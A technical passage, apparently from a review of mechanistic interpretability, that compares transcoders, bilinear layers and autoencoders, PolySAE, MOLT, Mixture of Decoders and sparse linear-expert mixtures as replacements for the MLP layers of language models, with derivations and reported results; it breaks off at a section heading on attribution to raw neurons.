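The products in a real model come from gated neurons, which output $\sigma(g)\,u$, where $g=w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x$ and $u=w_{\text{up}}\cdot x$. When $g$ is large and positive, the output is nearly $g\,u$. For GELU, which Gemma uses as its $\sigma$, $\sigma(3)$ is already 2.996. When $g$ is very negative, $\sigma(g)$ is close to zero, and so is the output. Strong outputs therefore come mostly from positive $g$ and have the same sign as $u$. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the two signs about equally common among strong activations.

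In this regime the neuron's gradient is approximately

$$\nabla_x\big(\sigma(g)\,u\big)\approx u\,w_{\text{gate}}+g\,w_{\text{up}}$$

If $g$ and $u$ have similar magnitudes, the gradient points along $w_{\text{up}}+w_{\text{gate}}$ when $u$ is positive and along $w_{\text{up}}-w_{\text{gate}}$ when $u$ is negative. There is a geometric reason to expect similar magnitudes. In the models that Shabalin and Piotrowski surveyed, the two weight vectors are nearly perpendicular. Suppose they also have equal length, and the input has fixed strength and lies in their plane at angle $\theta$ to $w_{\text{gate}}$. Then $g\,u$ is proportional to $\cos\theta\sin\theta=\tfrac12\sin 2\theta$, so the neuron responds most strongly at 45 degrees, along the sum of the two vectors, and equally strongly but with the opposite sign at −45 degrees, along their difference.

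Shabalin and Piotrowski call these the neuron's effective encoders. They averaged the gradient direction over strong activations for 300 neurons from three layers of Gemma 3 4B, and the averages roughly matched the prediction.

A transcoder can therefore imitate each neuron with one latent per sign. Measure $g$ and $u$ in units large enough that $\sigma(g)\approx g$ for positive $g$, and choose biases that make the imitation exact at $g=1,\ u=\pm1$:

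$$\text{ReLU}(g+u-1)-\text{ReLU}(g-u-1)$$

The first latent adds the neuron's output vector and the second subtracts it.

| $g$ | $u$ | Neuron | Two latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The latents match both the neuron's output and its gradient near the points in the first two rows, so they capture its behavior when it is strongly active and $g$ and $u$ are in balance. They do not reproduce its weak activity, and they grow in proportion to the input, while the neuron's output grows with the square of the input. In the fifth row, the output is correct only because two active latents cancel, so a selection rule that kept just one of them would make it wrong.

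The last row is the most serious failure. The gate is closed and the neuron is inactive, but the first latent responds the same way to a sum of 2 whether it comes from both readings or only one. A third latent that reads $u-g$ would fix this row, but it would also fire when $g$ is negative and $u$ is positive, where the neuron outputs almost nothing.

A whole layer of Gemma 3 4B would need 20,480 latents with one latent per sign, or about 82,000 with the eight-latent version of the product. Both fit within the 262,000 latents of the widest open transcoders, but too many latents would be active at once. Nearly every neuron has nonzero $g$ and $u$ on every token, so copying all 10,240 products at 2.5 active latents each would keep around 25,000 active, compared with 47 in one open transcoder for that model. A sparse transcoder therefore has to omit most of the small products, which is acceptable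 if the model doesn't depend on them.

### Bilinear MLPs

The most direct way to keep products explicit is to remove $\sigma$ from the gated MLP altogether. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, study the layer that remains:

$$\text{Bilinear}(x)=W_{\text{down}}\big(W_{\text{gate}}\,x\odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big)$$

It has exactly as many parameters as the gated layer. Every output is now a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs. To see which pairs matter for some output direction $r$, collect the weights into a matrix $Q$, with one term per neuron:

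$$r\cdot\text{Bilinear}(x)=x^\top Q\,x,\qquad Q=\sum_i (r\cdot w_{\text{down},i})\;w_{\text{gate},i}\,w_{\text{up},i}^\top$$

Since $x^\top Qx$ does not change when $Q$ is replaced by the average of $Q$ and its transpose, we can take $Q$ to be symmetric. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors $v_i$ and real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which gives

$$x^\top Q\,x=\sum_i\lambda_i\,(v_i\cdot x)^2$$

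This sum of squares of single projections is exact. The identity used above for a product is the smallest example. For $xy$, the matrix has zeros on the diagonal and ½ elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are ½ and −½, its eigenvectors point along $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, and the formula gives $((x+y)^2-(x-y)^2)/4$.

Pearce and colleagues found the same pattern in a six-layer bilinear model trained on children's stories. One of its output features fires on negations such as "not" and flips the sentiment of the expected next word. The feature's matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel. When a negation feature is also present, the contribution with the positive eigenvalue is larger. An approximation from those two eigenvectors correlates with the feature's activation at 0.66, or 0.76 on inputs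 where the feature is active.

This example is cherry-picked, as they acknowledge, but output features in general seem to need few squares. In three bilinear language models, Pearce and colleagues used eigenvectors to approximate the activations of latents from SAEs trained on MLP outputs. On inputs where the latent was active, the approximation from a single eigenvector had an average correlation of about 0.65 with the true activation, and two eigenvectors gave more than 0.75 for most latents. The correlation depends heavily on how long the SAE was trained. In one of the models, sixteen times as much training raised the mean correlation for two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, while the SAE's normalized error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15.

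Language models with bilinear layers perform nearly as well as those with SwiGLU, the gated layer used in Llama and Qwen. In a six-layer model with about 30 million parameters, the final loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU after training on the same amount of data. With equal training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336.

Pearce and colleagues also converted an existing model, the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama. SwiGLU's nonlinearity is $g\cdot\text{sigmoid}(\beta g)$, which becomes linear at $\beta=0$, so they lowered $\beta$ to zero over 120 million tokens and then trained for another 280 million. The final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy given the same extra training with its gates intact, and the gap was still closing.

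The bilinear layer replaces the whole MLP, so there is no reconstruction error. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), a precursor of this work, contrasts bilinear layers with transcoders, which it says end up circumventing the MLP. But the bilinear layer explains a different model from the original. TinyLlama's computation could have moved elsewhere during the 400 million tokens of training used to convert it, and nobody can tell from the converted model's weights what the original gates were doing.

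Without biases, a bilinear layer gives the same output for $x$ and $-x$ because both factors change sign, whereas a gated neuron that is strongly active on $x$ is nearly inactive on $-x$. Biases break the symmetry by adding a linear term and a constant. Pearce and colleagues mostly left biases out because their models did equally well without them, but a layer meant to imitate an existing gated MLP would presumably need either biases or a gate.

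### Bilinear autoencoders

Products can also serve as the latents of a dictionary. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, give each latent two reading directions, $l_j$ and $r_j$, and the activation

$$f_j=(l_j\cdot x)(r_j\cdot x)$$

The autoencoder reconstructs the $d\times d$ table $xx^\top$ of all products between entries of $x$, approximating it by $\sum_j f_j\,l_jr_j^\top$. It uses the same vectors for encoding and decoding, so the layer has $2d$ parameters per latent, like an ordinary SAE. The table would be far too large to build during training, but the squared error can be computed from just the activations and the dot products between latents, in time proportional to the square of the number of latents.

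On one layer of a small Qwen model, with 16,384 latents, Dooms and Gauderis made activations considerably sparser without raising the error. They also compared the method with a TopK autoencoder that had 50 active latents. They doubled the autoencoder's error because a small squared error in $x$ roughly doubles when measured on $xx^\top$. After this adjustment, the bilinear versions had lower error on most layers.

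This comparison provides little evidence about accuracy at a usable L0. Bilinear latents have no cut-off, so they are rarely exactly zero, and the sparsity penalty only makes most of them small. When Dooms and Gauderis imposed a hard limit with TopK, they needed more than 500 active latents to match the error of their other versions. Putting a nonlinearity on one of the two readings, as a real gated MLP does, also made reconstruction worse.

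A latent can combine several products. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, define

$$z_i=x^\top W_i\,x,\qquad W_i=\sum_j C_{ij}\,l_jr_j^\top$$

and compare three restrictions on the mixing weights $C$. In the strictest version each latent is a single product. In the middle one, only 0.1 percent of the entries of $C$ may be nonzero, which with 8,192 latents and 16,384 products leaves about 16 products per latent. The third has no restriction. On every layer they tested in a Qwen 3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters, the unrestricted version had the lowest error and single products the highest.

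The ordering supports the idea that many concepts occupy several dimensions, but the unrestricted latents are harder to read because they spread over nearly all dimensions, whereas five dimensions capture most of the middle version's latents well. The method also does worse on larger models at a fixed size. On Llama 3.2 1B, whose vectors are twice as long, the table has four times as many entries and reconstruction was much worse, though the TopK baseline also did worse.

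Using products also does not remove the instability of ordinary dictionaries. Dooms and colleagues compared bilinear autoencoders that differed only in their sparsity penalty and found 15 to 50 percent agreement between individual latents. The spaces they spanned agreed by more than 90 percent when the penalties were similar.

Both kinds of bilinear autoencoder describe activations that the model has already computed. They do not map an MLP's input to its output, so they cannot replace an MLP. They also cannot distinguish $x$ from $-x$, because their target, $xx^\top$, is the same for both.

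### Products between latents

A third design keeps ordinary latents and puts the multiplication in the decoder. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, motivate it with the word "Starbucks". An SAE with one latent for stars and one for coffee can only add two fixed vectors when both are active, so it cannot tell the brand from a text that mentions both things, unless it spends a third latent on the brand. Their decoder adds terms for pairs and triples of latents:

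$$\hat x=b+Az+\lambda_2\,C_2\,(U^\top z)^{2}+\lambda_3\,C_3\,(U^\top z)^{3}$$

Here $z$ holds the sparse activations, and the powers apply entry by entry. $U$ compresses the activations to a short list of numbers, typically 64, and $C_2$ and $C_3$ map the squares and cubes of those numbers back to the model's space. If $U_{ir}$ is the weight of latent $i$ in the $r$-th number and $c_r$ is the $r$-th column of $C_2$, then latents $i$ and $j$ together contribute

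$$2\lambda_2\,z_iz_j\sum_r U_{ir}U_{jr}\,c_r$$

Giving every pair of latents its own vector would take an enormous number of parameters, since 16,384 latents form 134 million pairs. If all pairs share 64 output directions instead, modeling them adds about 3 percent to the SAE's size on GPT-2 small.

Koromilas and colleagues trained the design on residual-stream activations of four models, with three sparsity methods each and 64 active latents. Its squared error was worse than a plain SAE's in seven of the twelve comparisons, equal in two and better in three, all with the Matryoshka variant. Putting the reconstructions back into the model gave nearly the same prediction loss for both designs. The gains were in probing, where single latents identified labelled concepts more accurately.

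Setting $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ to zero turns the design back into a plain SAE, so its best achievable error can't be higher than the plain SAE's. In practice its error was often higher, which suggests a problem with training. In a test on GPT-2 small, a version with many more parameters for interactions had an error of 0.58, compared with 0.55 for the final design and 0.52 for the plain SAE. Evidently, either the SAE did not need more expressive power or the optimizer could not use it.

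*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) reports much larger gains from a similar idea, but most of them come from a linear term rather than from products. Claflin trained an SAE with 50,000 latents on the middle layer of a 3-billion-parameter model, together with two correction terms computed from the same latents, one linear and one that summed products of pairs. The reconstruction error fell from 0.275 for the SAE alone to 0.162. The linear term alone cut the excess KL divergence by 50.9 percent, and adding the products brought this to 51.9 percent. The products alone cut it by 8.6 percent, which is respectable for about 3 percent of the parameters, but Claflin found that most of this reduction overlapped with what the linear term could do.

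These results are not strong evidence against the view, because both designs decode vectors in the residual stream, while the view is about how an MLP computes its output from its input. A model can compute a product and then store the result along an ordinary direction, where a linear decoder can read it.

PolySAE's decoder might do better if it were trained to match an MLP's output given the MLP's input. In the example with 100 features, it would need only the five latents for the features present, compared with 970 active latents for the sum of ReLU latents, because the decoder would compute the ten products itself. But the 64 shared directions could become a bottleneck if the MLP produces a different output for each of thousands of pairs.

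### Putting products into a transcoder

A fair test would fit product latents to an existing gated MLP and leave the rest of the model alone:

$$\text{output}=b+\sum_{i\ \text{active}}\sigma(a_i\cdot x)\,(b_i\cdot x)\,c_i$$

Each latent has three vectors instead of two, so the layer is two-thirds as wide as a transcoder with the same number of parameters. The comparison should also match L0 and the training objective, and report KL divergence and Jacobian alignment alongside FVU.

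An MLP layer pruned to its strongest few neurons already has this form. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a single linear map to correct the output of such a layer, and the corrected layer had lower KL divergence than transcoders but higher FVU. This is encouraging for products, but the advantage could come from multiplication or from the exact directions the model learned, which the pruned layer also uses. Testing learned product latents would separate the two explanations. If they matched the pruned neurons on KL divergence and alignment, multiplication would be what transcoders were missing. If they did no better than ordinary latents, the advantage would come from the neurons' own directions.

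Product latents would not remove the limit on rank. The direction each latent reads now depends on the input, but each still writes along a single direction $c_i$, so $k$ active latents give a Jacobian of rank at most $k$. Exceeding rank $k$ with $k$ active units requires a unit that can write in many directions at once, such as a whole linear map.

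## The view that the unit should be a sparsely selected linear map

On the third view, this limit on rank is the transcoder's main defect. With 50 active latents, a transcoder's Jacobian has rank at most 50, while an MLP layer may respond to small input changes in thousands of directions. Its supporters want to keep the number of active units small but make each unit a matrix. Ten active matrices of rank 64 can together give a Jacobian of rank up to 640.

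### How much the limit on rank matters

An MLP layer already behaves like a large collection of linear maps. Take an ungated ReLU layer without biases, and let $m(x)$ have a 1 for every neuron active on $x$ and a 0 for every other. Then

$$\text{MLP}(x)=W_{\text{out}}\,\text{diag}(m(x))\,W_{\text{in}}\,x$$

so the layer applies the same matrix to all inputs that activate the same neurons. A gated MLP is curved, but near each input it is close to a linear map plus a constant, and its Jacobian is the matrix of that map.

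The most direct replacement would store one matrix for each group of inputs and look up the right one. In the absolute-value toy example with two inputs, each quadrant of the plane has its own diagonal matrix, with 1 or −1 in each diagonal entry. Four matrices with one active at a time therefore match both the output and the Jacobian exactly, whereas a transcoder with one active latent could not exceed an alignment of 0.71.

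Real layers have far too many combinations of active neurons for a replacement to store a separate linear map for each. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) counted these combinations in the two MLP layers of a small transformer, each with 256 neurons in use. Across 220,738 inputs, it found 67,313 different combinations in the first layer and 145,834 in the second, so each second-layer combination appeared only 1.5 times on average. A usable replacement has to assemble each of these maps from a few reusable pieces.

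It isn't obvious that the pieces need high rank. *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) measured ranks in trained gated experts, which are small MLPs, only a few of which run on each token. Nearly all the ranks equalled the maximum the matrix shapes allow. But the count included every singular value above a thousandth of the largest, and experts with random weights had ranks almost as high. High rank seems to come with the architecture, and it doesn't show that a model uses all those directions.

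The ceiling on Jacobian alignment depends on how quickly the singular values fall off. The table shows the ceiling given by the earlier formula for a 2,560-dimensional Jacobian with three invented patterns of singular values.

| Size of the $i$-th singular value | Ceiling at rank 50 | Ceiling at rank 640 |
|---|---|---|
| The same for all $i$ | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Proportional to $1/\sqrt{i}$ | 0.73 | 0.91 |
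| Proportional to $1/i$ | 0.99 | above 0.99 |

The rank limit is severe in the first row and harmless in the last. Raising it would also not fix the part of the mismatch that Shabalin and Piotrowski found when they compared transcoders with the same number of the MLP's own neurons.

### Skip transcoders

The smallest change that lifts the limit is the linear skip connection, which many of the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders have. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, proposed it for this reason. With the extra term $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$, the Jacobian for a fixed set of active latents is

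$$J_{\text{skip}}(x)=W_{\text{skip}}+\sum_{i\ \text{active}}d_i\,e_i^\top$$

This matrix can have any rank, but $W_{\text{skip}}$ is the same on every token, so it cancels when we subtract the Jacobians at two inputs. The difference has rank at most $2k$. The skip connection can therefore supply the part of the MLP's response that is constant across tokens, but everything that changes from token to token must pass through the latents.

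The Eckart–Young theorem, which identifies the best low-rank approximation of a matrix, now applies to the remainder $J_{\text{MLP}}-W_{\text{skip}}$, so the largest singular value of the mismatch is at least the remainder's $(k+1)$-th largest singular value. *Structural Correspondence and Universal Approximation in Diagonal plus Low-Rank Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same argument for networks whose layers combine a diagonal matrix with a low-rank one.

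Paulo and colleagues compared plain and skip transcoders on Pythia-160M, using 32,768 latents and 8 billion tokens of training text. With 32 active latents, the plain transcoder raised the model's prediction loss by 1.23 percent and the skip transcoder by 0.73 percent. With 64 active latents, the increases were 1.46 and 0.59 percent.

The plain transcoder did worse with twice as many active latents, which should not happen if training goes well, so the gap at 64 probably exaggerates the benefit of the skip connection. On larger models, skip transcoders were compared only with SAEs. On Gemma 2 2B, the loss increase was 0.53 percent for the skip transcoder and 1.60 percent for the SAE, but we can't tell from this how much of the difference came from the skip connection.

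Even so, the skip connection adds only about 10 million parameters to a 604-million-parameter transcoder on Llama 3.2 3B. Paulo and colleagues suggest comparing the connection with an affine map fitted directly to the MLP, which would show how far it simply reproduces the layer's linear part.

### Sparse mixtures of linear transforms

Lindsey and colleagues make the linear map itself depend on the input. Their sparse mixture of linear transforms (MOLT) computes

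$$\text{MOLT}(x)=\sum_t \phi(e_t\cdot x-b_t)\;U_tV_t\,x$$

where $\phi$ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU. Each term is one transform. For a transform of rank $r$, $V_t$ reads $r$ numbers from the input and $U_t$ writes them along $r$ directions. A single gate, with direction $e_t$ and threshold $b_t$, switches the transform on and scales it. Barez and colleagues describe the design as a shift from extracting features to extracting transformations, and Lindsey and colleagues introduced it partly because transcoders had turned addition into a long list of special cases.

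Differentiating one transform gives

$$U_t\big[\phi\,V_t+\phi'\,(V_t\,x)\,e_t^\top\big]$$

with $\phi$ and $\phi'$ evaluated at $e_t\cdot x-b_t$. The bracket has only $r$ rows, so the gate's own derivative adds no rank. The rank of the whole Jacobian is then at most the sum of the ranks of the active transforms, which is how ten transforms of rank 64 reach 640.

A rank-one transform is a product latent of the kind described earlier, with a threshold on its gate. Conversely, *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* shows that the hidden layer of a gated MLP is already a mixture of rank-one linear maps, one per neuron. On this reading, the original layer lacks sparsity.

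Higher rank pays when one feature interacts with many others. Consider again the layer with 100 nonnegative features that must output a product for each of 4,950 pairs. If $c_{ij}$ is the output vector for the pair $(i,j)$, with $c_{ij}=c_{ji}$, then

$$\sum_{i<j}x_ix_j\,c_{ij}=\sum_i x_i\Big(\tfrac12\sum_{j\ne i}x_j\,c_{ij}\Big)$$

The bracket is a linear map of the input with rank at most 99, and $x_i$ is its gate. If the features lie along perpendicular directions, 100 such transforms compute the layer exactly. When five features are present, five transforms are active and produce all ten nonzero products, whereas the ReLU approximation used 970 active latents. Sparse linear maps can therefore also handle products, at least when every product includes a feature that is usually absent.

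Capacity of this kind requires more parameters. A transcoder latent in a $d$-dimensional model has $2d$ weights, while a transform of rank $r$ has $(2r+1)d$, so one transform of rank 64 has about as many weights as 64 or 65 latents.

The sparsity penalty for each transform is its gate activation multiplied by the Frobenius norm of $U_tV_t$ (the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries). If the penalty omitted this norm, training could lower it by shrinking the gates and enlarging the matrices to keep the output the same.

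### How well MOLT fits

Lindsey and colleagues trained MOLTs on the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku and got the best trade-off between squared error and L0 by mixing ranks. For every transform of rank 512, they used two of rank 256, four of rank 128, eight of rank 64 and sixteen of rank 32, so each rank received about a fifth of the parameters. These mixtures did better than single-rank transforms with the same total number of parameters, although the researchers had not fully explored the possible allocations.

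Lindsey and colleagues then compared MOLTs with transcoders over a 1,024-fold range of compute. At each step they doubled both the number of parameters and the length of training, so each grew 32-fold overall. The smallest MOLTs, which by parameter count would have had roughly 3,800 transforms, achieved a better trade-off between error and L0 than the largest transcoders, which had about 10 million latents. Transcoders, unlike MOLTs, also appeared to stop improving towards the top of the range, though Lindsey and colleagues warn that poor tuning could have caused this.

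The factor of 1,024 comes from a comparison at equal L0, which favors the MOLT. Its transforms have an average rank of 83, and those of higher rank tend to be active more often. With 20 active units, a MOLT can therefore write along about 1,650 directions or more, compared with 20 for a transcoder. Matching the number of active parameters would be a much better way to compare the efficiency of the two designs. Counting one transform as one unit makes sense only if a person can understand it about as easily as one latent, which is a separate question.

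MOLT also differs from a transcoder in that it multiplies a gate by a linear function of the input and its units have high rank. Testing a MOLT made only of rank-one transforms would separate the effects of these two differences. If it captured most of MOLT's gain over the transcoder, the result would support the view that replacement layers need products, and rank would matter much less.

Lindsey and colleagues also measured Jacobian alignment, on the 18-layer research model but not on Haiku. MOLTs matched the MLP's Jacobian substantially better than transcoders did at the same L0. They attribute this to rank, which reasonably explains the gap. But the transcoders' alignment also seemed to get worse as they grew, while MOLTs' alignment was more stable. Rank can't explain that decline, because the limit on rank depends on the number of active latents, not on width. The kind of memorization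 Olah found in his toy model might explain it, since it needs spare latents.

The post is a preliminary update, and Lindsey and colleagues call its results incomplete. They expect that something like MOLT will be necessary to capture everything in a frontier model's MLP layers efficiently, but they do not call it strictly preferable to a transcoder. The November 2026 review by Barez and colleagues still relies on the 2025 post for its account of the method.

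### Mixture of Decoders

*Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* gives each unit a full-rank matrix instead. Its Mixture of Decoders (MxD) begins with a dense hidden vector $z$, computed by a trained layer of the same width and type as the MLP's own hidden layer. A gate then selects $K$ of $N$ linear experts and applies them to $z$:

$$\text{MxD}(x)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}a_n\,W_n\,z,\qquad W_n=\text{diag}(c_n)\,D$$

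The coefficients $a_n$ are computed by applying a linear function to $x$ and then TopK, so all but $K$ are zero. All experts share the matrix $D$, and each has its own vector $c_n$ with one entry per output coordinate.

Giving each expert its own matrix would be impractical, since one layer of Llama 3.2 3B with 86,000 experts would need more than 2 trillion parameters. With the shared matrix, each extra expert needs only $c_n$ and a gate direction, the same number of parameters as a transcoder latent. At 604 million parameters, the MxD for this layer has 86,015 experts and the transcoder has 98,304 latents. The MxD has fewer because its dense hidden layer and $D$ also use parameters.

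The key lemma is that if $c_n$ has no zero entries, then $W_n$ has the same rank as $D$. The proof takes two steps. Multiplying a matrix by another can never raise its rank, so the rank of $\text{diag}(c_n)D$ is at most that of $D$. And since $c_n$ has no zeros, $\text{diag}(c_n)$ has an inverse, which gives

$$D=\text{diag}(c_n)^{-1}\,W_n$$

By the same rule, the rank of $D$ is at most that of $W_n$, so the two ranks are equal. In the trained models, the experts' average rank was about 99 percent of the maximum.

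Full rank does not make the experts independent, though. Multiplying by a diagonal matrix only rescales coordinates, so

$$\sum_n a_n\,W_n\,z=\Big(\sum_n a_n\,c_n\Big)\odot(D\,z)$$

For example, suppose $Dz=(2,3)$ and two experts with coefficient 1 have $c_1=(1,-1)$ and $c_2=(0.5,2)$. Their outputs are $(2,-3)$ and $(1,6)$, which sum to $(3,3)$. Adding $c_1$ and $c_2$ first gives $(1.5,1)$, and multiplying that by $(2,3)$ coordinate by coordinate gives the same answer. However many experts are active, they only stretch, shrink or flip the coordinates of the shared output $Dz$.

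MOLT's transforms have lower rank than MxD's experts, but each has its own input and output directions, and their ranks add up. An MxD expert has full rank but very few free parameters of its own. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that low rank tends to make each transform narrower and more interpretable, but say they are not yet confident about the advantages of either design. No one seems to have compared the two directly yet.

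### How well MxD fits

*Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* reports experiments on GPT-2, Pythia 410M and 1.4B, and Llama 3.2 3B. Its total of 108 sparse layers is the number of trained replacements, apparently including the transcoders and skip transcoders used for comparison, not the number of distinct MLP layers. Each replacement was trained on 480 million tokens.

MxDs preserved the model's prediction loss better than both alternatives at every sparsity level. With the fewest active units, their normalized error was up to ten times lower than a transcoder's. They also beat skip transcoders that had slightly more parameters. In another test, GPT-2 and Pythia-410M continued 512 short prompts, first with the original MLP layer and then with each replacement. MxDs reproduced the original continuations word for word far more often than the other replacements did.

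These are large gains, but the dense hidden layer makes them hard to interpret. Suppose the hidden layer and $D$ copy the original MLP's weights, and one expert has a $c_n$ of all ones and a coefficient that is always 1. This expert alone reproduces the MLP exactly, so the error is zero with $K=1$, but the layer is no easier to understand than the original MLP. Low error at a small $K$ is therefore no evidence that the experts have divided up the computation.

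The trained MxDs developed a shared expert that was active on every token and performed a common base transformation. Their accuracy also hardly depended on $K$, as one would expect if the dense path did most of the computation. Varying $K$ at random during training largely removed the shared expert with little loss of accuracy, so the layers don't depend on it, but every version kept the dense hidden layer.

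One ablation is relevant to products as well as rank. For the smaller models, which use GELU, a hidden layer of ReLU units had up to twice the error of one with GELU units. For Llama, whose MLP is gated, an ungated hidden layer had almost ten times the error of a gated one. This fits the view that imitating a gated MLP requires products, although a gated hidden layer can also copy the original MLP outright.

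Another experiment varied rank more directly by building the experts from low-rank factors, while keeping the dense hidden layer, the total number of parameters and 32 active experts. Accuracy fell notably as the rank went down. Yet even the low-rank mixtures did far better than transcoders, so the dense hidden layer probably accounts for much of MxD's advantage.

The drop is also not evidence against MOLT. All the experts in that experiment shared one set of output directions, so a low rank confined the layer's output to the same small subspace on every token. Each MOLT transform has its own output directions, and different tokens can use different transforms.

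### When a sparse mixture can imitate a dense layer

MOLT and MxD both assume that a few units, selected for each token, can approximate a dense layer. *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (Boix-Adsera, 2025) proves that this depends on the inputs. On unstructured inputs, a sparse mixture cannot approximate even the identity function.

The proof concerns $d$-dimensional Gaussian inputs with equal variance in every direction. The mixture has $m$ experts, each a small MLP with $w$ neurons, and gives equal weight to the $k$ that are active. If $kw<d/2$ and $m^k$ is less than $e^{cd}$ for a certain constant $c$, the error on the identity function stays above another constant, whatever the weights.

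For the group of inputs that activate a given set of experts, the output depends only on the $kw$ numbers that the active neurons read, which cover fewer than half of the input's dimensions. The mixture could still return the other dimensions correctly if inputs in the group barely varied along them. But there are at most about $\log(1/p)$ directions in which a group containing a fraction $p$ of all Gaussian inputs barely varies.

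The last step is to show that most inputs belong to groups that are not too small. There are at most $(m+1)^k$ groups. Those with less than a third of $1/(m+1)^k$ of the inputs each therefore hold at most a third of all inputs between them. On the remaining inputs, the mean squared error is at least a constant multiple of

$$\frac{1}{d}\big(d-C\,k\log m-kw\big)$$

where $C$ is another constant and the total variance of the input is 1. The choice of experts does carry some information about the input, but only about $k\log m$ directions' worth.

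A mixture of 2,560 experts, each copying one input coordinate, loses most of a Gaussian input if it activates only the 50 experts whose coordinates are largest in absolute value. Those 50 coordinates hold only 14 percent of the variance. The same mixture perfectly copies inputs that have only 50 nonzero coordinates.

Boix-Adsera generalizes the favorable case to inputs that are sparse in a dictionary, meaning that each is a combination of at most $k$ out of $m$ fixed vectors $v_i$. Take the $v_i$ to have length 1 and to be nearly perpendicular. To imitate a linear map $A$, expert $i$ computes $A\,v_i\,(v_i\cdot x)$, and the gate selects the experts whose vectors make up $x$. Their outputs add up to

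$$A\sum_{i\ \text{active}}v_i\,(v_i\cdot x)\approx A\,x$$

The approximation would be exact if the vectors were perpendicular. If two of them have a dot product of 0.1, then for $x=v_1+v_2$ the approximation gives $1.1\,x$. These errors accumulate slowly. For 50 random directions in 2,560 dimensions, the squared error would typically be about 2 percent.

The same idea works for polynomials. A quadratic function takes two copies of its input, so we can write it as $Q(x,x)$, where $Q$ is linear in each copy. Replacing one copy with its expansion in dictionary vectors gives

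$$Q(x,x)\approx\sum_{i\ \text{active}}(v_i\cdot x)\,M_i\,x,\qquad M_i\,x=Q(x,v_i)$$

This has the form of a MOLT, with one transform for each dictionary vector and that vector's coefficient as the gate. The decomposition of the 100-feature layer was an example. Boix-Adsera proves a version for polynomials of any degree, in which the width an expert needs grows in proportion to the rank of one feature's interactions with everything else. For a quadratic, this rank is that of $M_i$.

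The theorems assume a gate that identifies the right dictionary vectors. Boix-Adsera points out that SAEs already find these vectors with a linear projection and TopK. However, real activations are only approximately sparse in any known dictionary, so the theorems show that sparse imitation is possible in principle, but not how accurate it is for an actual model.

### Testing the claim on trained MLPs

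Boix-Adsera trained student layers to imitate the middle MLP layer of Pythia-70M, Gemma 3 270M and Pythia-410M on activations from about 4 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Some students were narrow dense MLPs. The others were mixtures that selected from 10,000 or 100,000 single-neuron experts and added a shared expert, a small dense MLP that was always active.

The mixtures left much less variance unexplained than dense students with the same number of active neurons. On Gemma and Pythia-410M, some mixtures matched a dense student with eight times as many active neurons. Boix-Adsera then repeated the training on Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, and the advantage almost disappeared.

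The control shows that the mixtures exploit some structure in real activations beyond their covariance, but it doesn't show that this structure is a sparse dictionary. A mixture would also benefit if the activations merely fell into many clusters, because it could assign different experts to different clusters.

The students are also weaker evidence for high-rank units than the name "mixture of experts" suggests. With one neuron per expert, each active unit writes along a single direction, so the limit on rank applies to them as it does to transcoders. They differ from transcoders mainly in having a dense part and a router separate from each neuron's own reading of the input. If anything, their success suggests that rank-one units can work quite well when the choice of active units has its own parameters.

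They were not especially sparse either. On Pythia-70M, whose vectors have only 512 entries, a mixture with 256 active neurons and no shared expert left 2.97 percent of the variance unexplained. Moving half of those neurons into a shared expert reduced this to 2.28 percent, although the new layer could represent strictly less. Making the router's weights low-rank also restricted what the layer could represent, but generally improved the fit on real activations. Both results suggest that how easily a layer trains can matter as much as what it can represent.

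### Linear experts trained into the model

The closest development of the idea in 2026 leaves imitation behind. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, trains language models whose MLP layers are sparse mixtures from the start:

$$\text{output}=\sum_{i\ \text{selected}}g_i\,w^{\text{out}}_i\,(w^{\text{in}}_i\cdot x)$$

A router computes a score $g_i$ for every expert and keeps the eight largest. Each expert is a rank-one linear map, and the full layer adds several such mixtures in parallel. The selection is the layer's only nonlinearity.

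Schug compared these models with ones that used ordinary MLPs, gated MLPs or two kinds of mixture-of-experts layer, at four compute budgets and up to 4 billion parameters. The linear experts were competitive at every budget and improved on the dense layers. In the largest models, each token activated fewer than 0.1 percent of the MLP parameters.

Adding a nonlinearity to the experts made the models worse. A model with 1.2 billion parameters had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 18.2 with linear experts, and between 20.6 and 21.1 with any of three standard nonlinearities. Multiplying a score by a linear reading and selecting a few of the results evidently provided enough nonlinearity.

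Each of the parallel mixtures applies a map of rank at most eight to a token, so a language model can predict text well without a high-rank map inside each unit. The same may not hold when replacing the MLPs of existing models. A dense layer may have spread its computation over many directions because nothing in training discouraged it, and a faithful replacement would have to reproduce the computation in all of those directions.

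## The view that the original neurons are already the better units

The first three views all call for training a new layer to imitate the MLP. The fourth is to keep the MLP's own neurons and read only the few that matter on a given token or prompt. Few researchers had taken this option seriously, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues had tried neurons in place of transcoders and found that they had higher reconstruction error and matched the model's predictions less closely, but the neurons were selected only by activation size. Two papers from 2026 report much better results, one by selecting neurons by their effect on the output and the other by slightly retraining what the selected neurons output.

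### Attribution on raw neurons

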